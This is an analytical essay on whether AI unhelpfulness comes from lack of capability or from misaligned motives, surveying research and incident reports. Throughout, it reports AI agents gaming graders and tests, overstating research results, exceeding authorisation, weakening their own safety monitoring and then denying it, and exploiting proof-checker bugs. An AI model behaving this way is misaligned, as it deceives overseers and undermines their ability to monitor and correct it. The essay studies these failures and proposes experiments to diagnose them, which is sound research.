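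Researchers call this a "knowing-doing gap". When Schmied and colleagues had Gemma try every button once at the start, it did almost as well as UCB. Smaller versions of Gemma also did better after further training that rewarded high payouts. With an extra reward for pressing untried buttons, the share of buttons tried rose from 50% to 70%.

Someone who thinks motivation is the main difficulty can say that Gemma's behaviour was aimed at repeating actions that had already been rewarded, and that new rewards redirected it. Someone who stresses capability can reply that Gemma was unable to act on its own conclusion until it was trained to. An easy test would be to tell the model to press the button with the highest value, even if it has never tried that button. If this closed the gap between Gemma's conclusions and its actions, Gemma could have acted on them all along. The models in these experiments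 were small or medium-sized and date from 2024, so the gap may be narrower in current models.

### Answers a model holds but cannot give

A model may also hold information that almost never appears in its output. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) tested three small open models on about 1,700 factual questions, such as who wrote a book or which company made a product. The study collected 1,000 answers to each question from each model and used another model to grade them. It then paired every right answer to a question with every wrong one, and measured knowledge as the share of pairs in which the right answer scored higher.

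Gekhman and colleagues calculated the scores in two ways. External scores used the model's output, such as how likely it was to give an answer or to call that answer true. Internal scores came from a probe they had trained on other questions to recognise right answers from the model's internal activity. Suppose a question has two right answers and five wrong ones, which makes ten pairs of one right and one wrong answer. If the external score ranks five pairs correctly and the internal score ranks seven correctly, the model's knowledge is 0.5 by the external measure and 0.7 by the internal one, a relative gap of 40%. The average gap across the three models was also 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma.

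For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model had never produced it in 1,000 attempts. A model that fails 1,000 times in a row probably has a true success rate below 0.3%. By most ordinary standards it can't answer the question, even though it in some sense contains the answer.

A model has no obvious reason to conceal the name of a record label, so these failures don't look like unwillingness. The probe was trained on about 2,000 marked questions, so some of its success may come from that training rather than from the model. If researchers changed the internal activity that the probe reads and the model then gave the right answer, this would show that the model can use the information.

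### Guessing instead of admitting ignorance

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) describe asking the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and telling it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong, when it could have said that it didn't know. By the standard that Ren and colleagues used in MASK, these answers were not lies, because the model had no consistent belief for them to contradict.

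Pretraining is part of the explanation. Kalai and colleagues prove that a pretrained model's rate of false statements is, roughly, at least twice its error rate in telling true statements from false ones. A model that misjudges 10% of statements will therefore get about 20% or more wrong when it produces its own. Birthdays are especially hard because they follow no pattern. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the model should get at least a fifth of them wrong.

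Later training could teach the model to admit ignorance, but most tests discourage this. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that is 10% sure of a date earns 0.1 points on average by guessing and 0 by admitting it doesn't know. A developer who trains for high scores will therefore get a model that guesses.

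Confident fabrication can involve failures of both capability and motivation. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* treats it as a form of reward hacking, because the people who compare responses often prefer confident answers. On this reading, the model lacks the fact and could say so, but has been trained not to. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites evidence that larger models can judge fairly well how likely they are to be right, at least on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions. It also cites a proof that no language model can match the truth on every input. This limits what models can do, but it doesn't force them to invent things. As Kalai and colleagues point out, a model that always replied "I don't know" would make no false statements.

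Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence target *t* in the question. A right answer still earns 1 point and "I don't know" earns 0, but a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*). A model with a chance *p* of being right then scores, on average,

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*),

which is above zero only if *p* is greater than *t*. With a target of 90%, a mistake costs 9 points, so a model that is 80% sure would lose a point on average by answering.

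The same rule could show whether a model can identify its own guesses. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 60 right, but declines to answer 40 of them once the penalty applies. If it gets 55 of the remaining 60 right, it must have been able to identify most of its guesses, whereas 36 right would mean that it declined at random.

### Requests that models misread

Models also misunderstand people, as they did in the coding sessions that Tang and colleagues studied. In an example from Kalai and colleagues, a user asks about phones, meaning landlines, and gets an answer about mobiles. Nobody could spot the misunderstanding from the question and answer alone. The model didn't know which kind of phone the user meant, and better motives would help only if they led it to ask.

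On long tasks, a model may also read an instruction correctly and later lose track of it. One of METR's tasks allowed only a few operations from a programming library, but models often used forbidden ones and scored very well as a result. METR could not tell whether the models had learned to ignore such limits or had forgotten this one, so it left the task out of some of its counts. Repeating the rule just before the model writes its code would help show which explanation is right. If the violations mostly disappeared, forgetting would be the better explanation.

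A model can also have a false belief and a bad aim at the same time. In another METR task, models often wrongly assumed that the answers to some contest problems were available and wrote code to read them. METR still counted these attempts as reward hacking because training might have taught the models to look for answers. Correcting the false belief would stop the search in this task, but models would probably still search in a task where the answers were available.

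Zhong and colleagues describe a case in which they could not tell whether Claude Opus 4.1 had invented an excuse or misunderstood what they wanted. They asked it to update database code that relied on outdated names for its settings, but altered a test to favour an old name. Opus made the code prefer the old name and justified this as "backward compatibility", which means keeping older programs working. Programmers often have good reason to want that, but here it contradicted the task. A second model checking for cheats accepted the explanation. Zhong and colleagues could have learned more by giving Opus the same task with a test that favoured the new name. If its concern for older programs then disappeared, the explanation was probably an excuse.

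To measure such failures, Schneier and Raghavan propose a "Genie coefficient", the gap between what a reasonable person would have taken a user's request to mean and what the AI did. They distinguish two kinds of genie. A Dionysus genie, named after the god who granted King Midas his golden touch, takes the request literally and does the wrong thing, such as buying a coffee plantation for someone who wanted a cup of coffee. A golem genie does what the user wanted but causes harm in the process, such as hacking the airline to book a flight.

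In both cases, the AI is assumed to be trying to comply. Either kind of failure could come from misunderstanding or from indifference, although the Dionysus genie seems to misunderstand the request, while the golem may understand it perfectly and give no weight to anything else. A high coefficient would not show which cause was responsible.

One proposed evaluation, which has no results yet, would give an agent the same request in several contexts that call for different responses, with real temptations to cut corners. It would count the agent's worst behaviour rather than its best, weight each failure by the harm it could do, and stop an agent from earning a perfect score by refusing or asking endless questions. It would also test the same model with different tools and degrees of freedom, since these can make genie-like behaviour more or less likely.

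To help diagnose the failure, evaluators could also show a second copy of the model the request and its context, and ask which outcomes a reasonable person would reject. If that copy rejected the plantation but the first copy bought it, a lack of understanding would be unlikely to explain the purchase. If neither copy saw anything wrong with the purchase, the model probably misunderstood.

### A failed research project and an overstated report

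Some recent failures are hard to classify even with a good description of what happened. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an evaluation in which the research group Epoch AI asked AI agents to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published, which the models had never seen. The agents' experiments used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. The best agent, using GPT-5.6 Sol, achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. The models also overstated their findings in their reports.

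The failed research looks like inability, since the agents made many expensive attempts and still fell far short. The overstatement is harder to explain. People who stress capability can say that judging results is part of research, so an agent that is bad at research will often be wrong about how well it did. The agents also had never seen the human method, so they could not compare their work with it. People who stress motivation can say that training often rewards reports that sound successful, and that someone who doesn't know how well a project went can still admit that they don't know.

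Kosoy's approach would avoid the question of what the agents were trying to do. A developer could require every gain claimed in a report to match the measurements within a stated margin, and fail any report that broke this rule, whatever the reason. This would help a company decide which reports to trust, but not whether to train its agents in statistics or change what it rewards.

Evaluators could learn more from the agents' own records. If an agent had measured a small gain, noted that it was small and then reported a large one, poor judgement would not explain the report. Honest errors should also make results look worse as well as better, so if 20 reports contained mistakes and all 20 made the results look better, chance would be a poor explanation. A shared blind spot could still produce that pattern. To check for one, evaluators could give the same records to a fresh copy of the model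 and tell it that its job is to find exaggeration. If the copy corrected the figures, the model had the skill to report them accurately.

### Agents that weakened their own monitoring

In October 2026 OpenAI described two cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reported that one of the agents then denied doing so. Reuters' *OpenAI Says Its AI Agents Weakened Internal Monitoring System* (2026) reported that the incidents happened during internal coding tasks and that OpenAI did not consider them its most severe. The company said the behaviour might be "benign" over-persistence, meaning the agents pursued their tasks too stubbornly, but that it had no satisfying explanation.

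Over-persistence is already partly a motivational explanation. An agent that removes a safeguard to finish a task is acting against the company's wishes, even if it isn't trying to escape oversight. People who put motivation first would add that an agent that treats its monitors as an obstacle can be dangerous without being hostile to them.

Those who stress capability would point to the instructions, because an agent that receives broad permission to change some software may not realise that the permission does not cover the monitoring. Narayanan and Kapoor would probably also ask why the agents were able to change the monitoring at all. On Kosoy's view, "benign" has no exact meaning here until someone defines what the agents were permitted to do. A rule that no agent may alter its monitoring would have made both cases clear violations, whatever the agents intended.

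OpenAI could learn more by repeating the tasks with small changes. If telling the agents that the monitoring was off limits stopped the behaviour, they had probably misunderstood what they were allowed to do. If they weakened the monitoring even when it didn't get in their way, stubbornness about the task would no longer explain the behaviour, and calling it "benign" would be much harder to defend.

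The denial needs a separate test, because an agent can be mistaken about its own past actions. Long sessions sometimes exceed the amount of text a model can take in, and the agent may then be relying on a summary that omits the change. Investigators should first check whether the agent still had access to a record of the change when someone asked about it. If it did, they could give the same record to other copies of the model, asking some neutrally what had changed and others whether they had broken a rule. If the first group reported the change and the second denied it, the copies that denied it would have known about it.

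## Whether greater ability makes AI more helpful

An agent that weakened its monitoring because it misread its instructions might stop once it understood them better. But if training had taught it to finish tasks by any means, greater ability might only help it weaken the monitoring less visibly. The two views therefore imply different things about stronger models.

If AI is unhelpful mainly because it lacks capability, stronger models should fail their users less in every respect. A better coding assistant should find the holiday bug, infer that the firm closes on public holidays and keep an accurate account of what it changed. If the main cause is motivation, failures from lack of knowledge or skill should still shrink, but failures where the model could already have done better should persist or even grow.

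Both views predict fewer failures overall, so an overall score can't show which is right. Suppose an assistant repairs 40 of 100 faulty programs, admits it couldn't repair another 40, and alters the tests so that the remaining 20 pass. Its successor repairs 75, admits failure on 5, and alters the tests for 20. Users get a working program nearly twice as often, but the share of unrepaired programs on which the assistant cheats rises from a third to four-fifths.

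It also matters whether a model is stronger because it is larger, had longer training, or is simply newer. A new version usually differs from the old one in several ways, including training meant to improve its behaviour, so a trend across versions doesn't isolate the effect of ability.

### A small model that people preferred to a large one

OpenAI trained GPT-3 only to predict text. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI further trained three sizes of the same model design on people's preferences to make InstructGPT. People who compared the answers preferred those of the smallest InstructGPT model, which had 1.3 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), to those of the largest GPT-3 model, which had 175 billion.

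People preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of a GPT-3 model of the same size 85% of the time. This fell to 71% when GPT-3's prompt included a few worked examples. GPT-3 could therefore already write some of the answers people wanted, but did not write them when given an ordinary prompt.

The small model almost certainly contained less knowledge than GPT-3, but it was more helpful because it was trained to follow requests, whereas GPT-3 was trained to continue text. This is probably the clearest case in which changing a model's objective helped users more than making it a hundred times larger.

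However, the comparison measured which answers people preferred, and a small model that follows instructions still can't do tasks that exceed its ability. GPT-3 was also unusually easy to improve on, because nobody had yet trained it to be helpful. Developers now give nearly every commercial model some training on preferences, and it is harder to say how greater ability affects models that have already had this training.

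### Larger models knew more but were not more honest

Ren and colleagues, whose MASK benchmark separates lies from mistakes, compared 27 models from the GPT, Llama, Qwen, Claude and DeepSeek families. Models trained with more computing tended to be more accurate but less honest. The rank correlation with the amount of computing was 0.87 for accuracy and −0.60 for honesty, on a scale where 1 means that two rankings agree exactly and −1 means that one is the reverse of the other.

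Both views predict the rise in accuracy. The fall in honesty seems to count against the capability view, but some of it may arise because an answer can count as a lie on MASK only if the model has a consistent belief, and larger models more often do. It is safer to conclude that the models became much better informed without becoming more honest.

Ren and colleagues attribute differences in honesty mainly to how developers design and fine-tune their models. They also asked models to choose between outcomes such as returning a lost wallet with the cash intact and falsifying a financial report, and used these choices to calculate how much more each model valued honest outcomes than dishonest ones. Models that valued honesty more lied less, with a correlation of about −0.52 over all the examples. This fits the view that motives are to blame, but it doesn't prove that the preference caused the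 honesty, since the same training could have produced both.

They also tried to make two older models, the 7-billion-parameter and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2, more honest without teaching them any facts. Instructing the models to be honest and truthful raised their honesty scores by 12.2 and 8.8 percentage points, respectively. Adjusting their internal activity towards honesty raised the scores by 6.6 and 13.1 points. The models could evidently have told the truth more often than they did, though neither method came close to eliminating lies.

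Such trends can reverse, as one did on an older benchmark, TruthfulQA. Its questions invite popular misconceptions, and larger models at first did worse because they repeated those misconceptions more often. The trend then reversed with still larger models. This is better evidence that greater ability reduces false beliefs than that it reduces lying, because Ren and colleagues consider TruthfulQA mostly a test of accuracy. MASK's trend could also reverse, since its comparison ended with models from early 2025.

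### Whether stronger models fail more randomly

Persistent errors can have causes other than a wrong aim. Hägele and colleagues tested whether the failures of capable models are mostly inconsistent. They measured incoherence, the share of a model's error that varies from run to run. In every leading model they tested, incoherence rose as the model reasoned more or took more actions.

Harder questions tend to need more reasoning. To control for difficulty, Hägele and colleagues compared each model's answers to the same question. Answers with more reasoning than usual were about as accurate on average as those with less, but their errors were clearly more incoherent. Yet allowing models to reason for longer slightly reduced incoherence in all but one of them. Unusually long reasoning may therefore be a sign that a model is struggling, rather than the cause of its inconsistency.

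The effect of model size was less clear. Hägele and colleagues tested versions of the open model Qwen3 with up to 32 billion parameters on general-knowledge questions. The larger versions made fewer errors at every level of difficulty. Their remaining errors were also less incoherent on easy questions, but on the hardest ones incoherence stayed level or rose, and the data were noisy.

Incoherence is measured as a share, so it can rise even if a model hasn't become more erratic. In the following made-up figures, a larger model scores worse despite improving in both respects.

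| On hard questions | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Bias² | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Variance | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| Total error | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Incoherence | 40% | 60% |

The large model varies less from run to run than the small one. Its incoherence is higher only because its consistent errors have shrunk even faster.

Hägele and colleagues found something similar in a toy experiment, in which they trained models of several sizes to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped surface. As model size increased, bias fell much faster than variance. They take this to mean that models learn the right objective sooner than they learn to pursue it over many steps. That would be encouraging about models' motives but worrying about their competence. However, every training example moved towards the right point, so the models had no wrong objective to learn.

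Hägele and colleagues express the same reservation about their other tasks, which had definite right answers. They worry that if a developer rewards the wrong thing, the resulting bias will account for most of the remaining error as other kinds of error disappear. Their results therefore support the capability view mainly where developers can say exactly what they want.

The paper's prediction about long tasks deserves some doubt as well. It argues that random errors accumulate over a series of actions unless something corrects them. Steady errors accumulate too, and in a simple model they do so faster. If each step adds an independent random error with variance *v* and a steady error of size *b*, then after *n* steps

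Variance = *nv* and Bias² = *n*²*b*².

With *v* = 1 and *b* = 0.1, the random part of the squared error is 100 times as large as the steady part after one step. The two are equal after 100 steps, and after 1,000 the steady part is ten times as large. The steady part grows faster because steady errors all push the same way, while random errors partly cancel. These numbers are only illustrative, since real agents notice and correct some of their errors, and Hägele and colleagues found that incoherence rose over the lengths they measured. But a slight bias towards the wrong goal could be hard to see in short tests and still decide the outcome of a very long project.

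### Training that teaches a model to please its grader

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested whether more reinforcement learning makes a model prioritise the automatic grader that scores it over its users or developers. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards.

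Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes trying to please a grader from reward hacking. The boat-racing system, for example, hacked its reward without any concept of a grader. Conversely, a coding model may leave the tests alone only because it expects a grader to catch tampering. Its user gets honest work, and an ordinary evaluation would not distinguish it from a model that wants to help.

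Højmark and colleagues, who work at Apollo Research and OpenAI, separated the two by changing what models believed:

1. They took saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from earlier and later in one training run, which aimed at capability and included no safety training.
2. They made two copies of each version. One copy trained on thousands of invented memos, articles and other documents implying that the grader prefers one coding style and users prefer the opposite. The other copy trained on documents with these preferences swapped.
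3. They gave both copies coding tasks and compared how often each used the style that the grader supposedly preferred.

The documents had to describe conflicting preferences because, in preliminary experiments with models trained to please a particular party, models that read about only one party's preference often inferred that others shared it. Such a model might then have adopted the grader's style to please users.

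Later versions sided increasingly with the grader, on average, across 14 coding evaluations. When the documents described a conflict between two other parties, such as users and European Union law, the models' behaviour changed comparatively little over the run. The increase was therefore mostly specific to the grader. The comparison was needed because a stronger model might simply have been better at using anything it had read.

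In another test, with more at stake than coding style, the model had promised a supervisor to be honest but could complete its task only by breaking that promise. The documents said either that the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, or the reverse.

| How often the model broke its promise | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
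| Earlier version | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Later version | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Believing that the grader rewards finishing multiplied the odds of breaking the promise by about 2 in the earlier version and about 68 in the later one. The later version was able to keep its promise, since it did so 91% of the time when it thought the grader wanted honesty. Inability is therefore a poor explanation for why it broke the promise 87% of the time when it thought the grader rewarded finishing. This result comes close to showing directly that training for ability can worsen a model's aims.

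These results may not generalise. The versions came from a single run, and the o3 that OpenAI released had been through safety training. All the tests involved coding, where training rewards are especially prominent. Models can also recognise this kind of test. OpenAI's later GPT-5.5 treated a conflict between a user and a grader as a trap and wrote the code the user preferred.

An attempt to repeat the result on another model also failed. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) applied the method to Olmo 3, an open model whose developer published versions from before and after this kind of reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. This was one person's course project, and Olmo's training may have differed from o3's in some way that matters. But the original trend also rests on one model, so the failure should carry some weight.

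Højmark and colleagues cite related evidence from other models. Anthropic found that Claude Fable 5's unspoken reasoning about graders increased during training. When researchers suppressed the model's internal representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and it earned less reward. METR also detected cheating at a higher rate in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. Cawley, however, found that the latest models cheat far less on complex tasks, so cheating has not simply risen with each new model.

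Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) offers a mathematical framework for explaining why a trait becomes more or less common during training. Teun van der Weij and colleagues, including researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, break this change down into the training pressures that produce it. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward.

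Training on more varied tasks could favor a general habit of working out what the grader will reward over tricks that work on only one task. Suppose a developer trains a model with 1,000 attempts at a single task. A trick that works only on that task can earn reward up to 1,000 times. If the developer instead uses 10 attempts at each of 100 tasks, the trick can earn reward at most 10 times, but the general habit can still earn it up to 1,000 times.

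Varied training should favour both seeking reward and trying to do what the user wants, because both strategies work on nearly all tasks as long as graders reward doing what the user wants. Their results differ on tasks where the grader is wrong. If 5% of tasks reward a doctored test or a false report, a reward-seeking model can gain on those tasks and lose nothing on the rest. Better graders would shrink this advantage, but making the model larger would not.

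### Tasks that agents still cannot finish

Some limits on AI's helpfulness are plainly limits of ability. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examines how much the company's coding agents speed up its own research, and where they still do badly. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that in October the agents completed without human help an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the estimate rose from 13% to 35%.

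The averages combine very different success rates, such as 79% on tasks that involved monitoring training runs and only 25% on those that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users. Unwillingness is a poor explanation for this difference, because the agents would have to be keen on monitoring but indifferent to writing this code. Researchers were also willing to use the agents. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reported that some ran up agent bills of as much as $23,000 a day, although OpenAI still considered humans central to developing AI.

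These failures are quickly becoming less common. In seven months, the share of two-to-four-hour tasks that agents failed to finish unaided fell from 77% to 54%. This fits the expectation that ordinary progress will solve much of the competence half of the problem. The exact pace is uncertain because researchers may have learned to hand over the tasks that suit agents best, which would exaggerate the improvement, or begun to hand over harder ones, which would hide some of it. METR's researchers have a similar problem with public models. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities useful for AI research were also becoming harder to measure.

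A completion rate also doesn't show what an agent did when it failed. A user loses some time when an agent stops halfway and explains what went wrong, but may lose far more when it reports success on the same unfinished work. Both failures count equally against the 46%.

Progress also removes some failures of ability more slowly than others. Rabanser and colleagues found that reliability has improved much more slowly than accuracy, so people who worry about unreliability can accept that ability is growing fast without expecting the problem to disappear soon.

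### A stronger model that OpenAI did not release

In September 2026 OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra. Zeff (2026) reported in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, for The Wall Street Journal, that the model was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without human help. But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it was less honest than they were about which actions it had and had not taken, and more inclined to go beyond what the user had authorised. It would continue without asking permission, and sometimes turned to outside tools and services when this might be unsafe.

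People who stress motivation predict this pattern, and the evidence for it comes from a company with a commercial reason to release the model. OpenAI confirmed that it had shelved the model, and *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) quotes its explanation in the title. OpenAI had strengthened its alignment training and raised its thresholds after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, so it might have released a similar model a year earlier. But the higher thresholds don't explain why the model did worse than its predecessor on the same qualities.

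Greater ability may have contributed to both regressions in less sinister ways. A strong agent can carry on where a weak one would often get stuck and have to ask for help, so it has more chances to overstep. If one agent completes 20 tasks and oversteps in 2, and another completes 80 and oversteps in 8, the second causes four times as much trouble but is no more inclined to overstep. An agent that takes hundreds of actions may also misremember some of them. Gangwar (2026) wrote in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that the model had tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers. Jain's description, that it wasn't always honest about its actions, is milder and leaves more room for the possibility that the model was confused. Tests like those in MASK would help show how much of the dishonesty was lying.

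OpenAI said that GPT-6 Astra, after new safety training, was significantly more robust than GPT-5.6 Sol to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a model to ignore its safeguards. A more capable model can therefore be safer, at least when its developer trains for that. GPT-6.1 Astra was more capable still, but its behaviour worsened in other respects. This suggests that such behaviour depends more on the details of training than on ability.

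### What more ability leaves unsolved

On this evidence, the simple version of the capability view is wrong. Stronger models know more and finish more work, but they have not automatically become more honest or more careful about permission. The strongest version of the opposite view, that bad motives must grow with ability, is also poorly supported. Honesty varied widely between models of similar strength, and developers have sometimes improved a model's behaviour through training.

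The evidence is weakest on misunderstanding, which matters a great deal to this dispute. Stronger models should misread requests less often, but none of these studies compares how models of increasing ability handle the same kinds of request. Users may also ask stronger models for more complicated things, so the number of misunderstandings could stay the same even as models get better at avoiding them.

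A more decisive experiment would give models of several sizes the same later training, as OpenAI did with InstructGPT. Researchers would then measure separately how often each model misread a request, failed at something it had understood, and misreported what it had done. They would also repeat the experiment with a faulty grader that rewarded false reports in a known share of tasks. If larger models reported their work more honestly even with the faulty grader, that would be strong evidence for the capability view. If they became more honest with the good grader but less honest with the faulty one, greater ability would be amplifying whatever behavior the developer had rewarded.

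## Whether a proof can replace trust in an AI's motives

A model trained with a faulty grader may learn to exploit its faults. Mathematics has an unusually good grader, because a computer can check every step of a fully written-out proof, and only those steps affect the result. If an AI delivers a sorting program with a proof that the program always sorts correctly, the user doesn't need to know whether the AI was trying to help.

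### Checking a proof without trusting its author

Lean, the proof assistant most popular with mathematicians, uses a small trusted kernel to check untrusted proofs (Freer and Subramanian, 2026, *Lean*, MIT lecture notes). The kernel decides whether each step follows from the rules of logic. It treats an AI's proof the same way whether the AI arrived at it by insight, guesswork or copying.

Checking a proof is usually much easier than finding one. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) states that a few hundred lines of human-written code can check a proof, so people need to understand neither the proof nor the AI that produced it. An AI that can't find a proof has none to submit. The coding assistant could change a 4 to a 5, but it could not have proved that its faulty program skipped holidays.

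Writing formal proofs used to be too slow for most purposes. Hales (2026) recalls in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack spheres, took about 20 years of human work. In September 2026 Anthropic announced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, for which AI had generated 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days. In November an AI-written Lean proof settled the Riemann hypothesis, as Breitner (2026) recounts in *Riemann con leche*. AI can also prove things about software. De Moura (2026) describes in *Lean* how a general-purpose AI converted the compression library zlib to Lean and proved the code correct for every possible input. Finding a proof is therefore less often the obstacle, and more depends on what people ask the AI to prove.

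### The sorting program that returns nothing

Suppose a user wants a program that sorts lists of numbers but specifies only that the output must be in order. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies this specification, because an empty list has no two numbers in the wrong order. The proof is very short, and the kernel correctly accepts it.

The user could add that the output must contain the same numbers as the input. Given 3, 1, 3, a program could still return 1, 3, since both lists contain only ones and threes. If each number must also appear as often as it did in the input, the only acceptable answer is 1, 3, 3. The specification still sets no limit on running time. A program that tried every ordering until it reached the right one would meet it, but 20 different numbers have about 2.4 × 10^18 orderings. At a billion orderings a second, the user might wait 77 years.

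*DafnyCert* (2026) offers a way to look for such gaps in specifications written in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. It calls a specification strong if each input has at most one allowed output. A sorting specification that requires only ordered output fails this test, while one that also requires the right number of copies of each element passes. A strong specification can still be wrong, because it might require descending order when the user wanted ascending.

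An AI's motives can still matter wherever the specification leaves it a choice. If a program sorts customers by surname, two customers called Smith can go in either order. With 100 such pairs, there are 100 yes-or-no choices, enough to hide a random 12-character password in the order of the list. Requiring customers with the same surname to stay in their original order would prevent this.

Experts also leave gaps in specifications. *DafnyCert* cites IronFleet, a verified system that runs across several computers. Its specification did not require the system to carry out each request exactly once, although the program happened to do so. A replacement that sometimes made the same payment twice could have met the same specification.

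### What a Lean check establishes

In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 45% of them with Lean code. A blog post from the Xena Project, *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), sets out four questions to ask about such code. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved*, which applied them to 26 Lean files of its own, gives them roughly as follows:

1. Does the Lean statement match the claim in words?
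2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the proof use only the stated axioms?
4. Does a second kernel accept it?

All 26 of Artificial Wasteland's files passed six kernels, yet 13 statements on its pages claimed more than the files proved.

The Xena Project gives an example of a false statement that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem. The statement is that *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* never equals *cⁿ* for natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n* with *n* at least 3. It is false because Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. For about 38 of the 290 OpenAI results with Lean code, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI never said that it did. One of these papers is about Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem open since 1960, but the headline theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary.

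Some statements are too long to check by eye. The company Axiom produced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, whose statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. The Xena post's author had met nobody who claimed to have checked the hardest of these definitions carefully, and considered the proof itself by far the best evidence that the statement was right. This makes sense for a famous theorem, because a careless definition would probably make it false and so impossible to prove. A proof is much weaker evidence that a software specification is right, because people often specify too little, which makes the proof easier.

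A Lean proof also doesn't show that a written proof of the same theorem is sound. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) argues that OpenAI's Lean proof about the equations of fluid flow doesn't correspond to its written one. Someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true can ignore this. But when an AI explains a verified program in plain English, the explanation could still be wrong, because the proof covers only the program.

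The kernel can also be wrong. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about repeatedly halving a number if it is even, or tripling it and adding 1 if it is odd. De Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the disproof exploited a missing check in Lean's kernel. An older version of nanoda, an independent checker, also accepted the disproof because of an unrelated bug.

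The prover's motives could matter again here. An honest prover would rarely hit two unrelated bugs by accident, but one that aims only to get its proof accepted has a reason to look for them. Breitner has not yet seen an AI agent try this without explicit instructions. Some people suggested restricting the feature that made the false proof possible. De Moura rejected this because an attacker could bypass the feature, and the kernel has to reject bad proofs by itself.

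De Moura (2026) reports in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that Lean now comes with four extra kernels. Claude wrote one of them under Breitner's supervision and proved it consistent. The official kernel checked that proof, so users still have to start by trusting something, but a false proof now has to pass several different programs.

### When the AI writes the specification

Most users can't write a formal specification, so they may ask the AI to write it. Then the AI's motives and its understanding of the request matter again. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) describes how a model rewarded for passing a verifier can cheat. It can promise less about the output, accept fewer inputs, or tell the verifier to assume what the model should have proved. A coding assistant might specify that the date-counting program only has to work for weeks without holidays,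 which would be much like editing the test. The paper's training method therefore gives the model a specification and requires the model to return it unchanged.

Models also write bad specifications with no apparent intention to cheat. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) tested models on incorrect programs, and the models wrote a specification that was both well formed and consistent with the requirement for only about a quarter of them. In a smaller number of cases, the specification let the incorrect program pass, usually because the program's error had misled the model rather than because the specification was merely too weak. For example, a model that reads the faulty date program might specify that the answer is the number of weekdays, and the program would then pass even though it wrongly counts holidays.

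Ordinary tests can catch some of these errors. In *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026), which covers 110 Dafny programs, Claude Opus 4.5 sometimes wrote specifications that its programs satisfied but that tests showed to be wrong. To test a specification for sorting, a user can have the verifier try to prove, from the specification alone, that [2, 1] must become [1, 2]. If the specification requires only that the output be in order, the verifier can't prove this. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that AI could also find cases where two candidate specifications differ. A user who can't read either specification could still say whether [3, 1, 3] should become [1, 3] or [1, 3, 3].

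*SWE-Proof* (2026) formalised 500 real bug reports and requests from software projects. A quarter of the fixes by Claude Opus 4.8 that passed ordinary tests still failed on some other input. With a correct formal specification, the same model resolved 95% of the issues instead of 85%, so its failures fell by two-thirds. Many of its failures probably came from not knowing exactly what the user wanted, although the specification may also have helped Claude check its work.

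### Guaranteed safe AI

A specification for sorting only has to describe the program's output. For a car or a robot, people care about what happens as a result of the output. Dalrymple and colleagues propose a family of approaches called guaranteed safe AI, which has three parts:

- A world model describes mathematically how the AI affects its surroundings.
- A safety specification describes which effects are acceptable.
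- A verifier shows that the AI meets the specification if the world model is right, or puts a limit on the probability that it doesn't.

For a self-driving car, the world model would cover the car, other road users and the weather, and the specification would be a book of driving rules. Monitors would check whether the model's assumptions still held while the car was driving. If they didn't, a backup system that meets a smaller set of safety rules would take over.

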